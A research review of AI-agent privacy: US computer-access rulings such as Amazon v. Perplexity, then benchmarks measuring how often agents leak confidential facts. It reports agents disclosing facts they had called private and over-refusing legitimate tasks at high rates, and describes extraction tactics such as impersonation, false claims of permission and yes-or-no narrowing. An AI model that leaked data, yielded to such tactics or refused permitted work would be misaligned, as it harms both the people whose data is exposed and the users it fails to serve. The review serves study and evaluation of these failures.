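Computer-access law is less useful against disclosure. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer searched a number-plate database in return for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court found no violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, because a person with permission to obtain information does not break that law by having an improper motive.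 By that reasoning, if Dana's assistant may look up a record, it does not violate the CFAA by passing the record to the wrong person, though doing so may break a contract.

### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Tool owners may also want to keep an agent out altogether. Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company, has become the leading test of whether a user's permission is enough when the platform objects. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Ropes & Gray recount that Amazon told Perplexity its AI products were not welcome, and that Perplexity declined to add a label to the assistant's traffic that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

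In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for security. Amazon also argued that outside agents should operate openly and respect a business's choice not to take part, as food-delivery apps do with restaurants. According to Customer Experience Dive, Perplexity replied that Amazon did not believe in people's right to have an assistant act for them.

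An earlier ruling supported Amazon's position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had shared their Facebook passwords with a company that combined several social networks in one place. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could revoke the company's access despite the users' consent. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney took the same approach to Comet. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that she found Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of its customers' permission, and ordered Perplexity to stop. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect.

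On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's computer and exchanges data with Amazon directly. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating it. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They treated the assistant as a tool, so the person accessing Amazon was the user. On this record, Perplexity had not entered Amazon's servers. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

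The court also worried that, under Amazon's reading of the CFAA, ordinary shoppers might be committing a crime by using the assistant without Amazon's approval. The CFAA is a criminal statute, and courts resolve doubts about such laws in the defendant's favour. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes that the Supreme Court voiced a similar fear in *Van Buren* about treating every breach of a website's terms as criminal. In a brief described in the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the institute and civil-liberties groups warned that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalists and researchers who collect information from websites. EFF, a digital-rights group that also filed a brief, called the outcome correct both legally and technically.

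The judges held that Perplexity was not the one accessing Amazon, so they did not need to decide whether a user's permission overrides a platform's objection. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their statement that "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Ropes & Gray expect that the result might differ for an agent that contacts a website directly from its provider's servers. Many agents work that way. If Dana's assistant queried the vendor's database from its provider's servers, and the vendor withdrew the access key, *Power Ventures* could still be the closer precedent.

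The case also settled nothing about the screenshots. The assistant sends Perplexity everything on the screen, which may include the name and address of a friend who once received a gift from the shopper. The CFAA claim concerned access to Amazon's computers, and the friend is not a party to the case.

*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The August decision relied on a particular account of those servers, so new evidence about them could matter a great deal.

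Amazon has also turned to contract law. The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling did not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service, and such terms can be effective. LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop the company hiQ from copying public profiles, but Ropes & Gray point out that LinkedIn later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken its user agreement. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta, and told customers that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When it launched Muse, Meta had said that the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

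Contract law shifts some of the risk to users. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue the shoppers themselves, since the court has identified them as the people accessing its site. He worries that people could face liability for everyday browsing if they had to check every site's terms first. He accepts that businesses need some legal power to keep out hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more than they need.

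## How often do agents working for one person share too much?

Dana's employer would be responsible under the GDPR if its assistant told the client about Sam's medical appointment, so the employer has good reason to ask how often agents make such mistakes. Researchers try to measure this with benchmarks, sets of invented tasks that they give to many agents and score the same way. Published leakage rates range from under 1% to over 90%. Agents differ a lot, but much of this range comes from what each benchmark counts as a leak and who made that judgment.

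### How a disclosure test works

A disclosure benchmark needs a task, a store of facts, a recipient, labels for what the agent must and must not share, and a judge. Dana's meeting would make a usable test. The task is to answer the client's email, the store is everything the assistant can read, and the recipient is the client. A researcher might label the fact that 10 o'clock doesn't work as required, and Sam's medical reason and the employer's lowest price as forbidden. The judge, which can be a text-matching program, a language model or both, checks the reply for each item.

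Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, express this with sets. Let a be the agent's output, S the items it must share and P the items it must keep private. The agent completes the task if the output contains every required item (S ⊆ a). It leaks if the output contains at least one private item (P ∩ a ≠ ∅). Without the first condition, an agent could get a perfect score by never sending anything.

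Agents that refuse tasks can still look more discreet than they are. If an agent leaks in a share L of all scenarios and refuses or dodges a share R, its leakage rate on the tasks it attempts is

L / (1 − R).

GPT-5.4 leaked information in 18.8% of Goel and Gurevych's scenarios, not much more than the 13.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. But GPT-5.4 refused 41.9% of the tasks, while Opus refused only 1.7%. Adjusted for refusals, their leak rates were 32.4% and 14.0%.

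Early tests mostly asked models questions. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023) introduced ConfAIde, a benchmark with four tiers. The first asked how sensitive people would find a type of information, such as a social security number, without describing any situation. The first two tiers drew on a study of people's privacy expectations, and the higher tiers required more social reasoning. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) also had models write the email or post that might contain the leak. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate websites, using the researchers' own standard that an agent should use sensitive information only if the task needs it. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) notes that AgentDAM counted any use of the sensitive data as a leak, whoever received it.

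### Completing the task and leaking

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 invented office tasks. Each task required a message, which went up to a superior, down to staff, sideways to a peer, diagonally across the organisation, or out to an external party. The agent had access to four facts that the message needed and four that it should omit. In one task, a data scientist asks the agent to email the head of department for a bigger computing budget after some failed training runs. The agent finds usage figures that support the request, but also that the data scientist played video games during the failed runs.

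DeepSeek-R1 disclosed at least one sensitive fact in 15.8% of tasks, the lowest share of any model, and xAI's Grok-3 did so in 50.9%, the highest. DeepSeek-R1's low rate is less impressive because its messages conveyed only 53% of the facts they needed, compared with 95% for Grok-3. Models that conveyed more of the needed facts tended to leak more often, with a moderate correlation of 0.39. Models also leaked more in messages to superiors than to staff.

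Fu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the link. Small models overlook details in long documents, so they sometimes miss a secret and can't leak it. Larger models may also put a user's instructions ahead of unstated social rules. When the researchers told GPT-5 to be thorough, it leaked more and conveyed less. When the user listed sources to consult without first checking them for sensitive material, the share of tasks with a leak nearly doubled. Dana could easily give an instruction like that, such as "check my calendar and explain the problem fully."

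However, agents don't have to leak information to do a job well. Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in AgentCIBench, a simulated workspace with a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list and three other applications. On average, the agents leaked in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of them leaked in more than half. But among agents that completed over 75% of the tasks, the adjusted leakage rate ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an employer could tell little about an agent's discretion from its success rate alone.

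Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar spread among newer models with AgentCIScope, a benchmark of 936 tasks in 11 applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. All 12 agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, but their leak rates ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. The software around the model also made a difference, as Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw instead of Claude Code.

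The agents were much better at protecting information that is obviously sensitive. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit-card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers they should have withheld, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. We would expect this if the models relied on something like a list of sensitive types. It is hard to predict whether they would leak Sam's appointment, because they leaked medical information relatively rarely but leaked more from calendars than from any other source.

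### Small risks that add up

Dana might use her assistant for years, so even a small chance of a leak in each message matters. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) studied how leaks accumulate when a model remembers facts about its user. They invented ten people with an average of 147 remembered facts each, on topics such as money, health and relationships. The models wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. A typical task needed about seven of the facts, and about 84 were inappropriate to share.

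The measure, Violation@n, looks at each fact over the whole set of tasks. Let R(y, f) be 1 if message y reveals fact f, and 0 otherwise. Then

Violation@n = the average over all facts f of [the maximum of R(y, f)],

where the maximum covers every task in which f should stay private, with n messages written for each task. One disclosure to the wrong recipient is enough to count a fact as leaked, however many other messages omit it. If a model has a chance p of revealing a fact each time it writes a message, the chance that it does so at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 5% risk per message, for example, becomes a 23% risk over five.

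GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40, or 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. For a person with 147 facts, 25.1% is at most about 37 facts that reached somebody who shouldn't have had them. The percentage measures the share of facts leaked, not the share of messages containing a leak. It can only rise as tasks accumulate, so what matters is how far it rose and that GPT-5 leaked different facts when it received the same prompt again. A draft without leaks is therefore weak evidence that the next will have none. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a similar total for a small Qwen model, about 26% after 48 tasks.

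Some of the leaks Mireshghallah and colleagues reproduce are serious. One message told a landlord that the state nursing board had suspended the tenant's licence, and another gave an employer's benefits office the case number of a divorce. More often, a model chose the right topic but included too much detail. In messages to a university's financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but over five runs it also revealed 14.3% of those the office didn't need. When the researchers kept the number of useful facts in memory constant and added more that were inappropriate to share, violations rose steadily.

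Guo, Chen and colleagues found the same instability in agents that act through applications. Claude Sonnet 5 leaked in 49.4% of tasks on the first run, and in 68.7% of tasks at least once in five runs. The increase ranged from about 4 to 19 percentage points across the 12 agents, and was smallest for those that leaked in nearly every task on the first run.

### When the other side asks for more

In the tests so far, the recipient waits for a message. A client, an insurer or a letting agent might instead ask follow-up questions, and may use an AI agent to ask them.

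In *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026), assistants arranged travel, insurance or a house purchase with an outside agent that also tried to extract private information. The benchmark has 12 invented users and 611 attempts to obtain a private fact, each with a plausible excuse. For example, the outside agent asks about retirement plans, saying they would help it find a suitable property. According to *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, the outside agent gives up an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resists.

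The attempts succeeded between 37% and 88% of the time across seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. More capable models leaked more. Many of the cases required the assistant to describe a fact in general terms. For example, a house-hunter's assistant may mention that the family needs a guest room, but not that Lisa's parents visit from Vancouver every month. An assistant that could only share a fact in full or withhold it would fail such a case.

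Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reported far more encouraging results in *POLAR-Bench*. They gave each model a document, a task and a written privacy policy, presented as the user's own wishes. Another model then asked for both permitted and protected facts. The 7,852 cases combine five kinds of policy with five questioning tactics. The policies range from a list of forbidden fields to rules that conflict with the task, and the tactics include posing as an auditor and narrowing down an answer through yes-or-no questions. The strongest models withheld over 99% of protected facts and still shared most of what the task needed. Small models of the kind people run on their own devices did notably worse, and the weakest leaked over half the protected facts.

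The main difference is probably that Zheng and colleagues told the models what to protect, whereas Gomaa and colleagues' assistants had to work that out themselves. This could also explain why the two studies reached different conclusions about capability. In POLAR-Bench, models with higher scores on a difficult science test protected more facts, with a correlation of 0.75. Fu and colleagues argue that larger models get better at following explicit rules, while office privacy depends largely on unstated ones.

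The contrast could have other causes. The models in ConVerse were mostly older. POLAR-Bench also scores replies by matching text, which avoids the errors of a model judge but could miss a fact that an agent reveals in different words. And a written rule is not always enough, as Dong and colleagues' experiment with the planted memo showed.

### Recognising a private fact and withholding it

Agents often share facts that they would call private if asked. Shao and colleagues tested this with 493 cases in which disclosure would break a privacy norm. They gave each model a record of an agent's work up to the point of sending a message. In one version of the test, the model said whether the agent could acceptably share the sensitive fact with the recipient. In the other, it wrote the message to carry out the user's request.

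GPT-4 correctly answered 97.6% of the questions about whether a disclosure was acceptable, but leaked information in 26.4% of its messages. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 99.8% correctly and leaked information in 38.3%. Telling the models to protect privacy made little difference to what they sent. These models are now old. The right answer to every question was also no, so a model that objected to every disclosure would have scored 100% without understanding any of the cases. Even so, the models later made many disclosures that they had called unacceptable.

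Asking a model about a particular disclosure tells it the fact and the recipient and suggests that there may be a problem, but an agent in the middle of a task has to raise the question itself. In one of Goel and Gurevych's tests, a user tells the agent that Nora wants a status update and asks it to send her what remains on the to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7 reasoned that "All todos are unchecked, so all are remaining" and sent Nora all 12 items, including a visit to the vet and an outside business contact. It considered which tasks were unfinished but apparently not which of them concerned Nora. Agents leaked much less when Goel and Gurevych made them identify the recipient and the relevant norms before writing, so they probably already had some of the necessary knowledge.

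Shao and colleagues found, though, that some models mentioned privacy in the reasoning they wrote before acting and then sent the sensitive fact anyway. In *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, Mireshghallah (2025) reports that GPT-4 leaked confidential information in 22% of ConfAIde's scenarios with several parties, and that it had acknowledged the need for privacy in half of these leaks.

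CIMemories offers more recent evidence. GPT-5 supplied the labels and was also one of the models tested, so the facts it leaked were ones it had consistently labelled inappropriate for that recipient. It rarely did this in any one message, but over 40 tasks and five runs it inappropriately leaked a quarter of the facts.

If Dana's employer were choosing an assistant and asked it whether a client should learn about a colleague's medical appointment, the employer would probably get a sensible answer. But that answer would not be good evidence of what the assistant would put in an email.

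### Why the rates differ so much

The leak rate depends heavily on whether one counts facts or tasks. In CI-Work, GPT-5 disclosed 11.2% of the sensitive facts but leaked in 27.8% of the tasks. Both figures describe the same messages, so a message with a leak revealed about 1.6 of the four sensitive facts on average. A company worried about how much information it loses might prefer the first figure. Sam would care more about the second if his appointment were usually the fact that leaked.

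The number of private facts matters for the same reason. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of revealing each private fact it can see, independently of the others. With four facts, it would leak at least one in about 4% of tasks. With 84, the typical number in CIMemories, it would do so in 57%. Real disclosures are not independent, but Fu and colleagues saw this effect when they increased the number of sensitive and useful facts from one of each to 12 of each. GPT-5 leaked in more tasks but disclosed a smaller share of the sensitive facts.

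Judges also apply different standards. CIMemories counts a fact as revealed only if the message states it explicitly and in full, while PrivacyLens counts it if a reader could infer it. If Dana's assistant wrote that Sam was "seeing someone about his health", the PrivacyLens judge would probably count a leak and the CIMemories judge probably would not.

The choice of tasks can raise the rates further. Guo, Chen and colleagues rewrote their instructions to make oversharing more tempting, for example by asking for a complete briefing or for the exact wording of a source. They then ran every task on one agent and kept only the tasks in which it leaked. Goel and Gurevych used a search program that favoured scenarios in which trial agents both completed the task and leaked. Selecting tasks this way is a sensible method for finding weaknesses, but a leakage rate of 67.9% on such scenarios does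 not mean agents leak in two-thirds of everyday tasks. Goel and Gurevych treat their rates as a way of ranking agents.

Benchmarks can also miss leaks, especially if they examine only what an agent writes. *PrivacyFlow* describes SPILLage, a 2026 test on live shopping sites in which agents overshared through actions such as clicks and navigation five times as often as through written text. Simplified test settings may also hide leaks. When Goel and Gurevych had Claude Opus 4.7 operate the applications itself, instead of reading their contents as text, it leaked in 6 of the 14 tasks in which it produced a message or other output (42.9%), compared with 14.0% in the main test. Fourteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

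### Whose definition of sensitive the tests use

A leakage rate measures how often an agent shares information that it shouldn't, in somebody's judgment. In most newer benchmarks, that judgment came largely from a language model.

| Benchmark | Who decided what was private | What the rate counts | Range across models or agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyLens | US regulations, research on vulnerable groups and crowdworkers, with annotators confirming each case | Cases with a leak | 21.3–39.0% |
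| CI-Work | Models, with people checking the labels | Tasks with a leak | 15.8–50.9% |
| CIMemories | GPT-5, playing three kinds of people | Facts ever leaked, over all tasks and five runs | 14.8–69.1% |
| AgentCIBench | Models, starting from 28 situations written by the researchers | Scenarios with a leak | 13.7–98.3% |
| AgentCIScope | Models, playing three kinds of people and applying seven laws | Tasks with a leak | 32.5–94.4% |
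| ConVerse | A model, with the researchers checking | Successful attempts to extract a fact | 37–88% |
| POLAR-Bench | An invented user's written policy | Protected facts disclosed | Under 1% to over 50% |

The three kinds of people in CIMemories and AgentCIScope come from Westin's surveys of attitudes to privacy. One distrusts organisations that ask for information, one weighs the risks of sharing against the benefits, and one is generally unconcerned. The researchers kept a label only if the model gave the same answer in all three roles. This removes many borderline cases, so the remaining leaks should be hard to excuse. But one model playing three roles is a poor substitute for three people, and its answers may agree because it brings the same assumptions to every role.

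People who checked the labels mostly agreed with them. For CI-Work, agreement was between 82.5% and 95.0%. In a sample from AgentCIScope, a human annotator accepted 94.3% of the 157 private labels. One disagreement concerned a guest's personal preferences, which the annotator thought hotel staff could use to provide better service. Agents leaked personal preferences more than any other type of information, so a few of those leaks may have been reasonable disclosures. The same may be true of the list sent to Nora, since the user had asked the agent to send her what remained, and some people wouldn't mind a colleague knowing that they had to take a pet to the vet.

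AgentCIScope gives its labels a stronger legal basis than the others do. A model read the text of laws such as the GDPR and HIPAA and confirmed that they prohibited each disclosure. The labels are therefore based on legal text, but they still depend on a model's interpretation of it. A court might find that an exception applied or that the law did not cover the employer.

POLAR-Bench is unusual because it scores agents on whether they follow the user's instructions. That is reasonable when the information is the user's own, but it would not protect Sam. If Dana's policy covered her own address but not her colleagues' health, an assistant that told the client about Sam's appointment would still get a perfect privacy score.

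In AgentCIScope's main example, whether a disclosure counts as a leak can depend on the standard used. Maya, who coordinates recruitment, asks her agent to email a hiring manager about the candidates, using the original wording for anything that affects where they stand. GPT-6 Astra included a note that Julian, an applicant, had disclosed a criminal record for a minor offence in 2017 and that the company had not finished reviewing it. This was arguably what Maya had asked for. The benchmark counts it as a leak because the manager was not authorised to see background checks and because, according to the model, the disclosure broke several articles of the GDPR. None of the newer benchmarks took its labels from people in Julian's position, though researchers could ask real job applicants what a hiring manager should learn from a background check.

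## What happens when several people share one agent?

Dana's assistant has so far worked for her alone. Her employer could instead give the whole sales team one assistant, which Dana, Sam and their manager, Frank, would all instruct. Sam would then be a principal as well as a data subject, so he could tell the assistant what he wants. But anything Dana told it about him would also be in a system that Frank uses, and Frank may want to know why Sam is away.

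### Models built for one user

Chat models mostly learn from conversations between one user and one assistant. Yang and colleagues trace the assumption of a single user through two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a good reply to each prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns from people's choices between replies and typically gives each reply a single score, which can't show that the reply helped one user at another's expense. The chat model then learns to write replies that score well.

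The message format has the same limitation, because speakers' names are just text within a single user role. If Dana's message included the words "Sam: I don't mind the client knowing", the model could mistake them for Sam's consent.

Labeling speakers more clearly within the text may not help much. Yang and colleagues marked speakers with a phrase such as "Sam says", a colon, or tags like those in a web page, and the choice made little difference to how well models protected restricted information. They recommend formats that record each person's identity and permissions separately from the text.

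### The choice as a formula

Yang and colleagues describe the shared agent's task as choosing the action a that maximises

w₁U₁(a; C₁, p₁) + w₂U₂(a; C₂, p₂) + … + w_N U_N(a; C_N, p_N),

subject to a ∈ F(C_share, Π).

| Symbol | Meaning | In the sales team |
|---|---|---|
| a | What the agent does, such as replying, calling a tool or disclosing a fact | The email to the client |
| N | The number of users | Three |
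| Uᵢ | How well the action serves user i, including that user's privacy | Sam's value falls if the client learns about his appointment |
| wᵢ | The weight given to user i, which is zero or more | Frank's might be the largest |
| Cᵢ | User i's private information | Sam's medical reason |
| pᵢ | User i's role and level of authority | Frank is a manager |
| C_share | The information available for shared use under the access rules | The hours when each person is free |
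| Π | The policy, meaning the rules on precedence and access | The employer's rules for the assistant |
| F | The set of actions the policy allows | Emails that break none of those rules |

The policy contains two kinds of absolute rule. A precedence rule stops the agent from satisfying a junior user's request at the expense of a senior user's conflicting request. An access rule lets the agent reveal private information only to people the policy authorises. Without these rules, a large enough benefit to Dana and Frank could outweigh any harm to Sam.

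The formula separates the right to instruct from the right to receive information, but it doesn't determine who should have either. Yang and colleagues take the weights and permissions as given and test only whether models comply with them. People who don't use the agent, such as the client, have no term in the sum, so their protection depends on the policy or on a user who cares about them.

The formula also assigns private information to the user who holds it, so Sam's medical reason is part of Dana's private information as well as his own. This raises the problem of co-owners who disagree again, and an employer would need another rule for facts that one user holds about another.

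### Muses-Bench

Muses-Bench, a benchmark based on the formula, has three scenarios. In the first, several users give instructions that may conflict, and the model has to follow those with the most authority. In the second, it has to protect restricted information. In the third, it arranges a meeting for people who might not reveal all their commitments at once.

The second scenario is the most relevant to disclosure. The model receives a restricted resource, such as a salary database, and a list of the people allowed to see it. Another model plays the users for up to ten rounds. In some versions, users without permission falsely claim to have it, insist that the matter is urgent or pretend to be someone else. The privacy score is the percentage of unauthorised users who learned nothing protected, and the utility score is the percentage of authorised users who received what they asked for.

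GPT-5.2 scored 100 for privacy but only 61.2 for utility, so it failed to serve almost 40% of authorised users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served 97.5% of authorised users but scored 77.3 for privacy. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for utility, so a model can do well on both.

Privacy scores generally declined as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Between the first and last replies in the same conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.6 to 77.8, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 100. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, refused one unauthorised user access to a vault but later gave that user a secret session code, while still insisting that direct access was forbidden. An employer that tested an assistant with only one question per user would miss failures that appear later in a conversation.

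Yang and colleagues also reran conversations with just one person and the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score then fell by only 6.6 points over the conversation, compared with 20.2 when other users were present. GPT-5.2 instead leaked more when it was alone with an attacker, in 32% of conversations compared with none when legitimate users were present. But it also served only 60% of authorised users in a group, compared with nearly all of those who were alone with it. Other people's presence affects how models handle secrets, but an employer couldn't predict whether it would make a particular model leak more or less without testing that model.

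The meeting scenario shows that keeping track of several people is difficult in itself. The best model, GLM-5.3, failed in about a fifth of cases. When a single organiser answered for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints, the success rates of four models rose by 15 to 32 percentage points.

### Two labels for each fact

In Muses-Bench, the model has a list of who may see the secret, and some users are trying to extract it. A sales team would seldom have such a list or members trying to extract secrets. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) studies accidental leaks among cooperative colleagues who share an agent or a system of agents. Its benchmark has 265 invented scenarios in nine kinds of task, including scheduling meetings, assigning software work, discharging hospital patients and preparing museum loans.

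In each scenario, one user must make a decision using facts held by colleagues, and fixed rules determine the right answer. For example, a hospital patient who is not yet clinically stable stays in hospital. If the doctor reports that the patient is unstable, the coordinator making the decision needs no other facts. If the patient is stable, the coordinator also needs to know about the patient's mobility and the help available at home. Every task can be solved correctly without improper disclosure, so an agent never has to choose between protecting privacy and completing the task.

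Each fact has two labels. The appropriateness label records whether the agent should use the fact for the task. The visibility label records which users may know it, because of their role or because they were present when someone mentioned it. A test needs both labels, as Sam's appointment shows.

| | To someone who may know the medical reason | To someone who may not |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs the reason | Sam asks the assistant to request medical leave, and it tells HR why | While preparing that request, the assistant also saves the reason where Frank can read it |
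| The task does not need the reason | Dana asks who should lead a project, and the assistant tells her to avoid Sam because of his health | Frank asks when Sam is free, and the assistant mentions the medical appointment |

Only the top-left case is acceptable. A test that used only the appropriateness label would miss the copy that Frank can read, because the leave request does need the reason, and one that used only the visibility label would miss the advice to Dana, because she already knows about the appointment. The advice gives the information to nobody new, which makes it an example of the misuse that Datta wanted a sixth parameter of contextual integrity to cover.

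Gupta and colleagues also split facts that contain a useful part and a private part. In one example, almost identical to Sam's case, the agent needs to know that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. They track the two parts separately, so an agent can get credit for the useful part and still commit a violation with the private part.

### One agent or several

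Gupta and colleagues compared three system designs. In the single-agent design, one agent sees everybody's information. In the other two, each user has an agent that starts with only that user's information. The centralised design routes all messages between these agents through a coordinator, while the decentralised design lets each agent pass the conversation to whichever other agent seems most useful.

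They ran each scenario three times with eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and told the models to put privacy above all else. An appropriateness violation occurs when an inappropriate fact appears in the messages between agents or in the notes an agent gathers before deciding. The violation rate is the share of inappropriate facts that appeared there in at least one of the three runs. The table gives averages across the eight models, except in the last row.

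| | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate facts that surfaced | 36.8% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| Restricted facts that reached a user who should not have them | 100%, by definition | 15.3% | 16.3% |
| Needed facts that the system gathered | 96.0% | 70.0% | 56.9% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 48.9% | 53.4% |
| Runs with at least one failure | 100%, by definition | 84.4–100% | 79.6–100% |

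Dividing the information between agents reduced violations, but the systems also gathered far fewer of the facts they needed, so part of the improvement came from sharing less of everything. Claude Fable 5.1 lost less of its usefulness than most models. When it moved from a single agent to the decentralised design, the share of inappropriate facts it surfaced fell from 40.3% to 11.4%, and its correct decisions fell from 83.3% to 71.1%.

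The failure rates overstate how often the agents disclosed something they shouldn't have. A run fails if the system surfaces one inappropriate fact, exposes one fact to the wrong user or misses one fact that the task needs, so an agent can also fail by being too cautious. The single agent fails every time because the researchers treat anything it knows as exposed to all its users. That is a reasonable warning about the design, but it doesn't measure what the agent told anyone. The appropriateness rates also include facts that an agent wrote in its notes and might have left out of its final answer. Even so, the best combination, GPT-6 Astra in the decentralised design, completed only about one run in five without a fault, although every task had a faultless solution.

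### Leaks through shared memory

A team's agents would normally keep notes to avoid asking one another the same questions repeatedly. Gupta and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol in the decentralised design, giving each agent a private store of notes and access to a shared store that every agent could read and write.

With memory, the agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed, but they also committed more visibility violations. Counting both the agents' messages to one another and their memory stores, the violation rate rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strict the privacy instruction was. In the messages alone, the share of inappropriate facts fell from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strictest instruction, but the agents were sending fewer messages because they could look things up in memory instead.

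So the leaks had moved to the notes that the agents share. Dana's agent might save a note that Sam is unavailable from 10 to 11 for a medical appointment, so that the other agents can plan around it. Frank's agent could then read the reason without asking anyone. An employer that checked only the team's emails and the messages between agents would see nothing wrong.

Under the strictest instruction, the agents were to write to the shared store only what every team member was authorised to see and to leave out anything doubtful, but violations remained common. The stores in this test lasted for only one task, while a real team's notes might last for months. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that leaks accumulate when a model remembers facts across many tasks.

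### Facts that look relevant

Some kinds of facts leaked far more often than others. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the single agent, 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task leaked, compared with 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact and 42.9% of facts that seemed relevant to the decision but that the rules did not allow the agent to consider. The three kinds ranked in the same order in the other two designs.

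The agent was therefore very good at ignoring gossip. If Frank asked it to schedule a meeting, it would be unlikely to mention Sam's divorce but much more likely to mention Sam's medical appointment, which explains the gap in the calendar. An agent that treats relevance to a task as permission to disclose will protect Sam's information least when it would help someone else with their work.

Violations fell substantially when the researchers gave the agent a version of the useful fact without the private detail and marked that detail as private, but someone has to prepare this version and label the detail in advance.

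### How good the labels are

Gupta and colleagues had three annotators with expertise in information technology judge each of 600 facts to check the benchmark's labels. The majority judgment matched 86.5% of the appropriateness labels. In 80 of the 81 disagreements, the majority thought it appropriate to use a fact that was labeled inappropriate. The benchmark is therefore stricter than the annotators, who would probably excuse some of the violations it counts.

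Agreement on visibility was 80.6%, with a kappa of only 0.37. Kappa was low partly because a fixed rule lets the person who holds a fact see it and the person making the decision see whatever the decision requires. Agreement on labels that never vary does not raise kappa. Excluding the cases covered by the rule, agreement was 83.5% and kappa was 0.64. But the rule is open to question, because it assumes that anyone with a task may see what the task needs. A majority of annotators rejected the rule's answer in about a sixth of the cases it covered.

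For the remaining labels, a Gemma model played three people with different attitudes to privacy and took a majority vote. The annotators then judged whether each participant could realistically know the fact, which isn't quite the same as whether the participant should know it. For example, Frank could realistically learn about Sam's appointment by walking past Dana's screen. The visibility labels are best understood as a plausible set of office rules, which the benchmark applies consistently.

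The scenarios are also simpler than office life. Information arrives as tidy statements, and nobody lies, has conflicting goals or changes their mind about who may know something. Each scenario contains a single task, so the benchmark would miss a case where the assistant properly used Sam's reason for requesting leave but then repeated it in a meeting invitation a week later.

### Messages to a group

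A shared agent may also post in a group chat, where one message reaches everyone at once. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent then has to judge correctly whether each recipient may know each private fact. With four facts and 12 recipients, there are 48 combinations, and revealing one fact to one person who shouldn't know it is enough for a leak.

Their benchmark has 562 invented workplace chats in which an assistant answers a question on behalf of one user. To measure the effect of the audience, they gave models the same material in two versions, one where only the person who asked would see the reply and one where the whole group would. Both versions included a note about who should not receive the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14.2% of the private replies and 26.7% of the group replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 9.9% to 23.5%. Of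 the seven models, only a small Llama model leaked less in groups, and the difference was slight.

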